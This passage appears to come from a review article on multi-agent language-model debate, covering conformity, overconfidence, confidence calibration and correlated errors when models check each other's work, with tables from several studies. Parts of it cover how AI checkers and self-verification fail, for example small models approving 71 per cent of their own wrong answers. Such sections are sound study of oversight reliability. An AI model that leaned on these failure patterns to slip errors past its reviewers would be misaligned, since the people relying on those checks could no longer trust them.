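| Qwen, GSM-Hard | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Ministral, GSM-Hard | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| Llama, GSM-Hard | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Qwen, MMLU-Hard | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
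| Ministral, MMLU-Hard | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Llama, MMLU-Hard | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

Debate scored below self-correction in every row. Bertalanič and Fortuna report that debate did significantly worse than the better control for Qwen and Ministral, but not for Llama. Some gaps are small. Ministral's 3.3-point gap on MMLU-Hard is a difference of 10 answers out of 300, from three runs of the same 100 questions.

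Self-correction did much better here than in Huang and colleagues' experiments, where it usually lowered accuracy. Part of the gain came from using ten agents and a vote. The first instruction also asked for at most four lines, so the later rounds may simply have let the agents do working they had left out.

Debates used between 17,401 and 28,631 tokens per question, 2.2 to 3.4 times as many as self-correction. Most of the extra tokens were in the prompts the agents read. For Qwen on GSM-Hard, prompts totaled 3,060 tokens per question in self-correction and 15,812 in debate, while the agents wrote about 2,400 tokens in both.

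### Conformity

The researchers measured conformity as the share of agents that gave the most common answer among their peers in the previous round. It reached 85.5 per cent for Qwen on MMLU-Hard. The measure appears to include agents that already held that answer, so it doesn't show how many gave in to the majority. In the first round, before any discussion, 87.2 per cent of Qwen's agents gave their team's most common answer.

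A fairer test compares agreement after debate with agreement after self-correction. In the next table, agreement is the average share of agents that gave their team's most common answer. The last two columns give the team's agreement minus its accuracy, which shows how misleading it would be to treat nine matching votes out of ten as 90 per cent confidence.

| | Agreement, debate | Agreement, self-correction | Excess over accuracy, debate | Excess over accuracy, self-correction |
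|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM-Hard | 83.5% | 73.0% | 24.7 points | 12.0 points |
| Ministral, GSM-Hard | 42.3% | 55.2% | 21.6 points | 6.9 points |
| Llama, GSM-Hard | 67.6% | 46.5% | 28.3 points | 5.5 points |
| Qwen, MMLU-Hard | 90.1% | 81.7% | 29.4 points | 15.0 points |
| Ministral, MMLU-Hard | 83.5% | 84.1% | 21.5 points | 18.8 points |
| Llama, MMLU-Hard | 79.6% | 64.0% | 34.6 points | 16.3 points |

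Debate raised agreement by 8 to 21 points for Qwen and Llama, but not for Ministral. Agreement exceeded accuracy by an average of 27 points after debate and 12 points after self-correction, and the gap was larger after debate in all six comparisons. Qwen and Llama agreed slightly less after reading unrelated text than after self-correction, so the rise came from agents responding to each other's answers, not from longer prompts.

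More varied first answers didn't prevent this. Bertalanič and Fortuna increased the randomness of Qwen's sampling, which cut first-round agreement on GSM-Hard from 58.4 to 49.5 per cent. Agreement after the debate was still 82.5 per cent, almost the same as with the original sampling. Showing each agent only two of the others' answers did reduce agreement, to 78.4 per cent on GSM-Hard and 81.6 per cent on MMLU-Hard, but accuracy stayed below that of self-correction.

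### Correct answers that the team lost

Ministral lost the most correct answers. On GSM-Hard, its agents abandoned a right answer 70.0 per cent of the time after reading what the others wrote, and corrected a wrong one 10.7 per cent of the time. In 100 of 300 attempts, self-correction reached the right answer and debate didn't. In 96 per cent of those 100 cases, at least one agent had started with the right answer. In 56 per cent, a majority had, so a vote before the discussion would have been right.

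Qwen's agents abandoned right answers much less often, in 6.9 per cent of cases on GSM-Hard. When they corrected themselves without seeing other answers, they still abandoned right answers in 6.2 per cent of cases. Most of those losses therefore seem to come from asking the model again, whether or not it sees other answers.

Bertalanič and Fortuna also counted how often at least one agent held the right answer at the end. For Ministral on GSM-Hard, this happened on 53.0 per cent of questions, but the vote was right on only 20.7 per cent, a gap of 32.3 points. Such a gap alone doesn't show that discussion did harm. On MMLU-Hard, the gap was larger after self-correction than after debate for all three models, partly because at least one of ten agents will often pick the right option by chance when they disagree about four options.

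More worryingly, every agent in a team can abandon the right answer during debate. On MMLU-Hard, at least one agent ended with the right answer in 69 to 81 per cent of debates, depending on the model, compared with 88 or 89 per cent after self-correction. If no agent ends with the right answer, a reviewer that chooses among the final answers can't select it.

All of this evidence comes from small models without roles. In a preliminary test of the larger Qwen2.5-32B on 100 GSM-Hard questions, agreement reached 96.5 per cent, and no team changed its answer in the last round. Debate again scored lower than self-correction, at 58.6 per cent compared with 63.0 per cent. With Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, debate scored 90.0 per cent on MMLU-Hard, compared with 87.0 per cent for self-correction, though it scored slightly lower on GSM-Hard.

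### What happens to stated confidence

After debating GSM-Hard problems, Ministral's agents stated an average confidence of 98.1 per cent, but only 14.4 per cent of their individual answers were right, making them overconfident by 83.7 points. After self-correction, the same model stated 97.9 per cent confidence and was right 37.3 per cent of the time. Debate therefore lowered its accuracy but barely changed its confidence. The agents also agreed less after this debate than after self-correction, so their extreme overconfidence didn't come from consensus.

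The next table shows overconfidence and how much higher stated confidence was, on average, for right answers than for wrong ones, both in percentage points. A larger difference means confidence is a better guide to which answers are right.

| | Overconfidence, debate | Overconfidence, self-correction | Right–wrong difference, debate | Right–wrong difference, self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
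| Qwen, GSM-Hard | 41.8 | 43.7 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Ministral, GSM-Hard | 83.7 | 60.6 | 1.9 | 5.9 |
| Llama, GSM-Hard | 52.4 | 56.0 | 7.4 | 9.3 |
| Qwen, MMLU-Hard | 35.2 | 31.3 | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| Ministral, MMLU-Hard | 39.9 | 34.7 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Llama, MMLU-Hard | 40.9 | 43.4 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

Debate increased overconfidence in three rows and reduced it in the other three. Between 79 and 96 per cent of the confidence scores were already 100 before discussion, so there was little room for them to rise. But the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers was smaller after debate in every row.

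Pitre and colleagues' agents started with lower confidence, so it could rise further. Between the first and last rounds, average confidence rose by 10.5 points to 89.3 per cent in discussions that ended wrong, and by 5.5 points to 93.1 per cent in those that ended right. These figures imply starting averages of about 79 and 88 per cent, so the gap shrank from roughly 9 points to 4. Agents that switched answers also became more confident, by an average of 10.6 points in discussions that ended right and 7.4 in those that ended wrong.

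The figures don't prove that discussion caused the increase, because no control group answered again without reading other agents' messages. Discussions that ended in the right answer also started with confidence closer to 100 per cent, which left less room for it to rise. If the averages include teams that agreed at once, they exaggerate the contrast between right and wrong outcomes, because those teams had no later round in which their confidence could change, and they produced 39 per cent of the right outcomes but only 11 per cent of the wrong ones.

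When a stronger model was given separate roles, its confidence after discussion was also a poor guide to accuracy. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026), a sceptic, an advocate and a subject expert judged whether a set of evidence supported a claim, using 1,950 examples from six datasets. All three agents ran on GPT-5.5 Chat, which newer OpenAI models have since overtaken. Each agent gave a verdict alone, then read the others' arguments and could change its verdict.

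After the discussion, the correlation between confidence and correctness was only 0.10, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Verdicts given with at least 90 per cent confidence were right about 58 per cent of the time, less often than those given with 60 to 70 per cent confidence, which were right 62.9 per cent of the time. The agents' final confidence correlated much more strongly with their own earlier confidence, at 0.69.

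Still, AUROC rose from 0.535 before the discussion to 0.606 after it, so the confidence scores became slightly more useful. This is the opposite of what happened to the small models. Ji also found that hiding the earlier round from the agents lowered accuracy on one dataset from 83.6 to 78.8 per cent, so reading the arguments seems to have helped there. But most second-round arguments were close in meaning to one from the first round. All three agents had the same evidence, and a second round gave them no way to find more.

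The three experiments only partly support the claim that debate makes models overconfident. Discussion made Qwen and Llama agree more than their accuracy justified, and the comparison with self-correction makes that result fairly convincing. The evidence that discussion directly raises stated confidence is weaker, because Bertalanič and Fortuna's models had almost no room for an increase and Pitre and colleagues had no comparison group.

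### Disagreement that changes nothing

Developers often try to prevent premature agreement by telling agents to challenge each other. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) tested how much such instructions affect agents' later choices. Teams of two or three agents discussed 50 multiple-choice questions about political and social opinions. Some teams used copies of one model, and others combined different GPT-5.6 models or mixed GPT-5.6 models with models from other developers. Before each reply, the agent received an instruction to be friendly, neutral or hostile. It then replied, stated how far it agreed with the argument it was answering, and gave its current position.

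The instructions strongly affected what the agents said about each other's arguments. Depending on the team, 71 to 96 per cent of friendly replies reported strong agreement, compared with 10 to 19 per cent of hostile ones. A separate model's ratings of the replies' text mostly matched these reports. Yet an agent's final choice was the same as its first in 92.2 to 96.6 per cent of comparisons.

Qian could also read the probabilities that two open models gave to each option. Once an agent had stated its choice, that option's probability stayed close to 100 per cent, even after another agent objected. One of the models, Qwen3.8-27B, did agree less strongly with its own reasoning after an objection. When asked to rate its earlier statement, it usually moved from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" without changing its choice.

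Opinion questions have no correct answers, so the experiment doesn't measure accuracy, and an agent that keeps its opinion isn't making a mistake. The experiment does show that a lively discussion is poor evidence that any agent reconsidered. A hostile checker may raise many objections without changing the proposer's answer, and two agents that politely agree may have held the same view from the start.

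### Teaching agents what confidence means

Other researchers have tried to improve the confidence estimates that discussions produce. In collaborative calibration, an early method from 2024, several agents, some with tools such as web search, answered a question separately. They then argued about the candidate answers and adjusted their confidence in response. The method needed no further training, but it relied on models to judge how much an argument should change their confidence.

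Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, trained that ability directly. Each agent states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10, which the researchers convert to a probability $w$. If $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the agent's reward for its confidence is proportional to

$$z\log w + (1-z)\log(1-w)$$

An agent earns the highest average reward when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. An agent that is right 70 per cent of the time averages −0.61 if it states 70 per cent, but −0.93 if it states 95 per cent, because confident mistakes are penalised heavily. The agents are also rewarded for answering correctly after they read the others' answers and confidence scores. This gives them a reason to learn when to take another agent's confidence into account.

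The theory builds on Choi and colleagues' counting model. In that model, an agent with three counts for the right answer and two for a wrong one has a 60 per cent chance of being right, and reading three right answers and two wrong ones leaves that chance unchanged. If each answer it reads is instead weighted by confidence, with 80 per cent for the right answers and 40 per cent for the wrong ones, its chance rises to 66 per cent. If the confidence scores are reversed, its chance falls to 54 per cent. Sharing confidence therefore helps only if right answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones, which was barely true of the untrained models in *The Cost of Consensus*.

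Zhu and colleagues also change how the debate begins. They sample more answers than there are agents, then pick a starting set with as many different answers as possible, which makes it more likely that at least one is right. They report that their methods beat both ordinary debate and a majority vote on six sets of reasoning questions. To credit the discussion with that gain, a developer would need to compare their methods with a vote that uses the same trained model and the same number of samples.

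Varied first answers probably aren't enough without the training. When Bertalanič and Fortuna made Qwen's sampling more random, the share of MMLU-Hard questions with at least one correct first answer rose from 75.3 to 80.3 per cent. Accuracy after debate rose by only one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance.

### Combining confidence from before and after a debate

Another option is to leave the agents as they are and calculate the team's confidence outside the discussion. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio, 2026) does this for two agents, each of which answers once alone and once after reading the other's reasoning. Its main method, confidence-gated fusion, has three steps.

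They first rescale each agent's confidence using answers they know to be right or wrong. They measure that confidence either from the probabilities of the words in the answer or by asking the agent how sure it is.

A gate then replaces each agent's original answer with its revised one only if the agent's odds of being right have grown by more than a set factor. Suppose the factor is 2.7. If an agent's chance of being right rises from 70 to 90 per cent, its odds grow from 2.3 to 9, so it keeps the new answer. A rise to 80 per cent would increase the odds only to 4, and the agent would revert to its original answer. The researchers chose the factor for each agent using another set of answers with known outcomes.

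In the last step, they combine the two remaining answers. With $o_1$ and $o_2$ as the odds that each agent is right, and agent 1 as the more confident, the odds for the team's answer are

$$(o_1 o_2)^w \ \text{if the agents agree}, \qquad \left(\frac{o_1}{o_2}\right)^w \ \text{if they disagree}$$

If the agents disagree, the team gives agent 1's answer. The exponent $w$ discounts evidence that the agents share. If two agents agree at 80 per cent confidence, each has odds of 4. With $w = 1$, which treats them as fully independent, the team's odds are 16, or 94 per cent. With $w = 0.75$ the result is 89 per cent, and with $w = 0.5$ it is 80 per cent, the same as for one agent alone.

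Without the discount, the combined confidence was too high. Fitting $w$ to known outcomes improved both ECE and the Brier score. Like Platt scaling, the discount keeps the answers in the same order, so any improvement in ranking must come from the other steps.

Elahi and colleagues tested the method in 30 combinations of model pairs and tests, using 14 open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. To measure how well confidence ranked the answers, they discarded the least confident answers step by step and averaged the accuracy of the rest. This measure suits a developer who sends doubtful cases to a person. The following results compare the method with a single agent that didn't debate, on three of the five tests, when confidence came from word probabilities.

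| Change in average accuracy as doubtful answers are removed | Ordinary debate | Gated fusion |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions | −1.6 points | +11.0 points |
| VAST, detecting an author's stance | −0.9 points | +6.3 points |
| EZStance, detecting an author's stance | −5.3 points | +4.6 points |

Ordinary debate was sometimes better than a single agent, gaining 7.6 points on college-level MMLU questions. But gated fusion and a variant of it ranked answers significantly better than a single agent, ordinary debate, or debate held only after a disagreement, whichever source of confidence was used. They also had significantly better Brier scores in 11 of 12 comparisons after a final rescaling, so the probabilities had improved too.

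The debate baselines reported only one agent's answer and confidence, which gave fusion an advantage because it could also use the other agent's agreement. That advantage can't fully explain the result, because a weighted vote between the two original answers did much worse. The same kind of vote was competitive when it also included the two post-debate answers. Discussion seems to have added something useful here, as long as the revised answers were not simply accepted as correct.

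### What separates the two groups of results

Roles don't explain why some procedures improved confidence and others didn't. Ji's agents had different roles, but their confidence was still a poor guide to correctness. Pitre and colleagues found that explicit roles had no detectable effect on how often a team failed.

The successful methods used known outcomes to learn how reliable an agent's confidence is. Zhu and colleagues did this through training, and Elahi and colleagues through rescaling. Both methods require labelled answers from similar tasks, and Afrin and Shihab's results suggest that settings fitted to one task may make confidence less reliable on another. In the experiments with poor results, the agents read and reported raw confidence scores, and most of the small models' scores were 100 from the start.

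Elahi and colleagues also kept each agent's answer from before the discussion. An ordinary debate replaces these answers, which are the best evidence of how many agents reached the same conclusion on their own. The gate restores an agent's original answer unless the discussion made the agent much more confident, and the discount stops agreement from counting as independent evidence when it isn't. The researchers found that the gate and the combination step each did substantially worse alone than together. No experiment has yet added these features one at a time to a larger team with roles.

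New evidence can matter more than any of these rules. When Pitre and colleagues let agents retrieve documents for questions that required several linked facts, the share of wrong final answers fell from 74.6 to 36.4 per cent. Going from three agents to seven had no significant effect.

A developer without enough data to fit a full method can save each agent's first answer and confidence before the agents see one another's responses. The developer can then use past tasks with known results to compare how often the team was right when its agents agreed from the start and when they agreed only after discussion. Those two success rates are a better basis for the team's reported confidence than the number of agents that agree at the end.

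## Does the checker need to be a different model?

Two copies of one model learned from the same text, so both may overlook the same bug even if neither has read the other's answer. A checker that runs on another developer's model might overlook different bugs. How much this helps depends on how skilled that checker is and how often it makes the same mistakes as the first model.

### What a second checker adds

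Suppose two checkers each miss 30 per cent of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 per cent. Checkers with correlated errors miss the same items more often than that. If $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the miss rates and $\rho$ is the correlation between the misses, the share of errors that both checkers miss is

$$m_1 m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, both checkers miss 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 19.5 per cent of errors. With a correlation of 1, they miss the same 30 per cent, so the second checker adds nothing.

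The table uses the earlier example of 100 answers, 60 of them right. Each checker also rejects 10 per cent of right answers, and the team accepts an answer only if both checkers approve it. The last column uses a correlation of 0.5 for the false alarms too.

| | One checker | Two, independent | Two, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 54 | 48.6 | 51.3 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 12 | 3.6 | 7.8 |
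| Accuracy among accepted answers | 82% | 93% | 87% |

A developer who wrongly assumed independence would state 93 per cent confidence in answers that are right 87 per cent of the time.

A different model can be worth using as the second checker even if it misses more errors than the first. Suppose the first checker misses 30 per cent of errors and the second misses 50 per cent, but the correlation between their misses is only 0.2. Then 19.6 per cent of errors get past both, almost the same as with two checkers that each miss 30 per cent and have a correlation of 0.5. A lower miss rate also helps. If the second checker misses 20 per cent and the correlation is 0.5, the share that gets past both falls to 15.2 per cent. An experiment that replaces the second checker with a stronger model from another developer changes both the miss rate and the correlation, so it can't show which one produced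 the gain.

### Juries and independently written programs

The mathematical case for asking several judges goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. It assumes that voters choose between two options, one of them correct, and that each has the same chance of being right, above one half, independently of the others. Under those conditions, a majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and its accuracy approaches 100 per cent.

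Voters who never influence each other can still fail the independence condition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns. They may have heard the same misleading witness, or they may share concepts and methods that lead them to the same error. Copies of a model share their training, and usually the prompt and documents too.

Suppose voters are right 70 per cent of the time on ordinary questions, which make up four fifths of the total, and 20 per cent of the time on misleading ones. On average, each voter is right 60 per cent of the time. If the votes were fully independent, a majority of 101 voters would be right 98 per cent of the time. In this example, it is right 80 per cent of the time, and adding voters can't improve on that, because the majority is nearly always wrong about the misleading questions. The size of the majority is also a bad guide to whether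 it is right, because about 70 per cent of voters support the right answer to an ordinary question, while about 80 per cent support the wrong answer to a misleading one.

Software engineers faced the same problem decades before language models. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and the system uses the output that most versions produce. *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the method to 1978 and notes that cost was a major obstacle, since three versions cost about three times as much as one. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and people have started experimenting with the method again.

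Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven programmers each wrote a version from the same requirements, and each version went through a million tests. The individual programs were extremely reliable, but two or more of them failed on the same test substantially more often than independence would predict. They rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level for this problem, a conclusion Ganssle quotes in a blog post on embedded software. The programmers had worked apart, so the shared failures must have come from something they had in common, such as the requirements or the difficulty of particular inputs.

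Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and the two researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli at NASA, argued that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very high reliability that life-critical software needs. A second version can still be useful, but a developer can't calculate its benefit by multiplying the failure rates.

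### How often models choose the same wrong answer

Language models share mistakes, even when they come from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest measurement of this, based on multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, it counted how often the two chose the same wrong option when both were wrong.

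| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong option | Expected from random wrong choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm | 71 | 60.0% | 33.3% |

Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even unrelated test-takers would agree more often than random choice predicts. But the differences between pairs of models are still informative. On HuggingFace, with other characteristics held equal, models from the same company chose the same wrong option 6.6 points more often than other pairs, and models with the same base architecture did so 7.6 points more often. On Helm, coming from the same company added only 2.2 points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average shared wrong options over 13 points more often than two models of average accuracy.

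A strong checker from another company may still share the proposer's mistakes, because the strongest models tended to make the most similar mistakes. Models from different companies may even be nearly the same. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same option on 99.87 per cent of the Helm questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public connection between them. All of these models are from 2025 or earlier.

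Kim and colleagues also used one model as a judge, with its answers as the answer key for the others. The judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. This effect was often larger for models from the judge's own company. The judge understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their correct answers as wrong when its own were wrong. A checker that solves the problem again and compares answers has the same weakness.

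Some shared errors are mistakes in the test. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions from MMLU-Pro that all 37 of its models got wrong. On one question, every model chose the same option, and on six more, 36 of the 37 did. Flawed questions explained some of this agreement, and in those cases the models may have agreed because they were right.

### When a vote lost to one model

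Correlated errors can make a vote among different models unreliable. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from 12 developers, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right on 90.5 per cent, or about 19 more questions. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, although with 15 models and four options, a lucky guess would sometimes be enough.

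The researchers' conclusion that voting doesn't help is too strong. The vote scored almost 10 points above the 15 models' average of 74.6 per cent, so voting would be a reasonable choice for someone who didn't know which model was best. A vote among the top four might have done better, since this one gave the weakest model, at 57.7 per cent, as much weight as Gemini. Still, correlated errors clearly lowered the group's accuracy a lot. If 15 models with this average accuracy had made independent mistakes, a majority would have been right about 98 per cent of the time.

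Some of the shared errors came from missing information. Two of the hardest questions depended on a government resolution that the models couldn't access, and another depended on a court ruling issued after their training. Adding another model lacking the same information would not have helped with these questions, but supplying the relevant document might have.

Manrique and colleagues also grouped the models by how often they gave the same answer. Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Gemini than to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in general the groups reflected ability more than developer. But this measure counts correct answers too, and two accurate models must agree often, so the result doesn't establish that strong models from different companies share more mistakes than models from the same company.

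### Strong checkers whose errors overlap little

A study of checkers seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked models whether long research reports and records of coding work met specific requirements, then compared their verdicts with human labels on a benchmark of 2,458 cases. The errors of three of the best checkers, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, overlapped on average by only 16.1 per cent on research reports and 20.6 per cent on coding.

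The two kinds of figure measure different things, so a pair of models can score low on one and high on the other. Suppose two checkers each judge 100 items and get 10 wrong, and four of those errors fall on the same items. Between them they got 16 items wrong, so the overlap is 4/16, or 25 per cent. Kim and colleagues' measure would be the share of the four shared items on which both models gave the same wrong answer. With yes-or-no verdicts, that share is always 100 per cent, because there is only one possible wrong answer.

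For a developer who wants a second checker to catch what the first one missed, the overlap is more relevant. But a low overlap doesn't mean the errors are independent. In the example, independent checkers would share only one error on average, an overlap of about 5 per cent. If the three strong checkers made independent errors, their overlap would be roughly 4 per cent on research reports and 7 per cent on coding, using balanced accuracy as an approximation of plain accuracy. The measured overlaps are about three to four times as high, and correspond to a correlation of around 0.2.

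Differences in strictness may also reduce the overlap. On coding, GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as requirements, while Gemini and Claude sometimes overlooked missing steps. A strict checker's errors are mostly rejections of correct work, and a lenient checker's are mostly approvals of incorrect work, so their errors fall on different items even if they notice the same things. The overlap alone doesn't show whether checkers differ in strictness or in what they can detect.

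Peng and colleagues found that repeated votes by one checker improved its verdicts, but most of the gain came within three to five votes. More votes can't correct an error that the checker makes every time.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found less benefit from using a different kind of checker. It compared language models with decision models, which are cheaper, faster judges, on similar tasks. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even at high effort. Passing cases from one type of judge to the other brought only small gains. The researchers could not tell whether the errors overlapped because of shared training, an overly literal reading of the criteria or disagreement among the human raters, which would make some of the "errors" debatable.

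### One more review from the same model or another one

Song's experiment tests this question most directly. It compared ten kinds of review, with 90 sessions of each, on 30 pieces of work containing 150 planted errors. Four kinds used Claude Opus 4.6, which had written the work and, according to the logs, inserted the errors. The other six used GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with and without the original request. All of these models have since been superseded.

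The table gives the share of planted errors that each kind of review found, the share of its reports that matched a planted error, and the F1 score, which combines the two and is high only when both are high.

| Reviewer | Saw the request | Errors found | Reports that matched | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 38.4% | 28.6% | 32.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | No | 39.8% | 27.5% | 32.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 29.3% | 29.2% | 29.0 |
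| Claude, fresh session | No | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6 |
| Claude, session that wrote the work | Yes | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | 23.9% | 34.2% | 27.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 24.9% | 30.6% | 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 20.0% | 35.1% | 24.0 |
| Claude, new session as a sub-agent | Yes | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8 |
| Claude, second pass in the same session | Yes | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7 |

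Reviewing in a fresh context improved Claude's F1 by a small 1.5 points, though the fresh reviewer also didn't see the request. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the second pass in the same session differed significantly from the fresh review, and it was worse. The weakest outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reviewed Claude's work no better than Claude did, so a different model is not necessarily a better reviewer.

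The case for using another model is stronger when a developer wants two reviews. In the first run, a fresh Claude review found 56 of the 150 errors and a GPT-5.4 review found 64. Both found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85, or 56.7 per cent. Two fresh Claude reviews together found 64, or 42.7 per cent. The 14-point difference was statistically significant, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 6.7 to 22.0.

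However, GPT-5.4 had found 64 errors on its own, as many as the two Claude reviews combined, so much of the mixed pair's lead could come from including a better reviewer. A fairer comparison is with two GPT-5.4 reviews. On the 29 pieces of work for which all the reviews succeeded, the GPT pair found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82. That lead of 4.1 percentage points was not significant, with an interval from 2.1 points in favour of the GPT pair to 10.3 in favour of the mixed pair. The result is compatible with either a useful benefit from mixing models or no benefit.

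The mixed pair's misses were not independent either. Together the reviewers found 56.7 per cent of the errors, whereas independent reviewers with the same individual success rates would have found about 64 per cent. Both missed the same 65 errors, which gives a correlation of about 0.31 between their misses. The overlap, meaning the share of errors missed by at least one reviewer that both missed, was 57 per cent. The correlation is only slightly higher than the one Peng and colleagues measured, but the overlap is far higher because each of Song's reviewers missed more than half of the errors.

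The best reviewer also depended on the material. On code, Claude's fresh reviews had an F1 of 40.7, higher than every outside model. On tutorials, all six outside conditions beat all four of Claude's. GPT-5.4 scored 42.1 there, and fresh Claude reviews scored 24.5. Song did not test these differences for statistical significance.

Outside reviewers also made false reports based on their own knowledge rather than on a defect in the work. Using a keyword search, Song classified 187 of their 1,995 unmatched reports as this kind. In 136 of these, the reviewer said that a feature or tool did not exist. A model with older or different training may not know about a recent feature that the proposer used correctly, so a team needs a way to check whether such features exist.

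Several weaknesses make the main result less certain than its p-value of 0.006 suggests. Song is the only author, and the paper has not gone through formal peer review. The records of the Claude reviews contain no raw model output. Song excluded one run because 92 per cent of its reported findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the files, and describes the remaining Claude records as unverified. The three fresh Claude runs varied widely, finding 56, 37 and 29 errors. The published pairing is one of the better pairings. Across all the runs, mixed pairs found between 44.7 and 56.7 per cent of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found between 30.0 and 42.7 per cent.

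The scoring may also have favoured the outside models. The work and the descriptions of its errors were in Korean, and the program that matched reports to errors relied partly on Korean keywords, but 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the first run were in English. GPT-5.4 ran in a tool that could read local files, and Song has no record of which folder it used, so it may have been able to read the answer files, although none of its reports mentioned them.

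These results suggest choosing the most capable reviewer first, whichever company made it. A different capable model is a sensible choice for a second review, but developers shouldn't expect it to remove most of the remaining errors.

### Do models accept their own mistakes more readily?

Another reason to use a different model as the checker is self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own work above equally good work from others. Several studies of models as judges have reported it. Self-preference can come from recognising a familiar style, but a model that repeats its own mistake when checking would produce the same pattern. Hiding who wrote the work could reduce favouritism based on authorship, but it wouldn't prevent a repeated mistake.

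Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, tested how well six small open models check their own answers to questions about medical images, such as which organ a scan shows or which side a finding is on. The models, which included Qwen3-VL-8B and MedGemma-1.5-4B, can all read images. Each model answered questions from five datasets, then judged in a fresh context whether its answers were correct. On average, the models accepted 71.0 per cent of their own wrong answers, and 48.5 per cent of all their verdicts were wrong.

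To separate self-preference from general leniency, the researchers then had every model judge wrong answers from all six, without saying which model had written them. They adjusted for some checkers accepting more answers overall and some models making more convincing mistakes. All six models were still more likely to accept their own errors, with odds between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high. At those odds, a model that accepts half of the comparable wrong answers from others would accept between 70 and 90 per cent of its own.

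Shared mistakes probably explain much of this. When the models solved the questions again without seeing the earlier answer, they repeated the same or a compatible error in 79.0 per cent of cases, which anchoring on that answer can't explain. The models also made limited use of the image. When the researchers replaced it with a similar image from another case, 66.4 per cent of the wrong acceptances and 70.4 per cent of the right ones remained.

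Such a checker can also do harm over several rounds. The researchers let a model revise its answers for five turns based on its own verdicts. Depending on the dataset, between 66.9 and 96.0 per cent of the answers that started wrong were still wrong at the end and had the checker's approval. The model corrected only 1.5 to 5.9 per cent.

This is good evidence that a small model should not be the only judge of its own reading of an image. It is weaker evidence about large models that check text or code, where the difference in difficulty between producing an answer and checking it is often greater. Reviewers from another model family also gave overconfident estimates, so using a different model does not guarantee good calibration.

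### Making one model's errors differ

A developer can also reduce shared errors without changing the model. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's information argument applies to any group of agents with the same evidence, whatever models they run on, so a checker that collects its own evidence has an advantage that a new brand can't supply. Jin and colleagues used this idea in a method called MirageCheck. It has three steps, each in a fresh context:

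1. The model answers the question again without seeing the first answer. If the two differ, the model turns the difference into a neutral question about the image.
2. It answers that question from the image without seeing either of the competing answers.
3. It compares the recorded observation with both answers, in random order, and keeps the original approval only if the observation supports the original answer.

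Suppose one answer places fluid in the left lung and the other in the right. In the second step, the model only has to report which side the image shows fluid on, so it can't simply defend its earlier diagnosis. In an early version of this test, the extra observation overturned 23.9 per cent of the wrong approvals and 12.1 per cent of the right ones. The finished method accepted fewer wrong answers than the best alternative that solved the question again, and had higher balanced accuracy. But it can't help much when the second answer repeats the first mistake, because there is no difference to examine.

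Another approach is to have the model express the same idea in two forms. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to formal specifications, which are logical statements of what a program's output must be. In one task, a program had to find the last place in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or return −1 if there is none. Qwen3.6-Flash wrote 30 specifications. The most common version, which appeared eight times, wrongly allowed −1 even when such a place existed. The correct version appeared five times, so a vote chose the wrong one.

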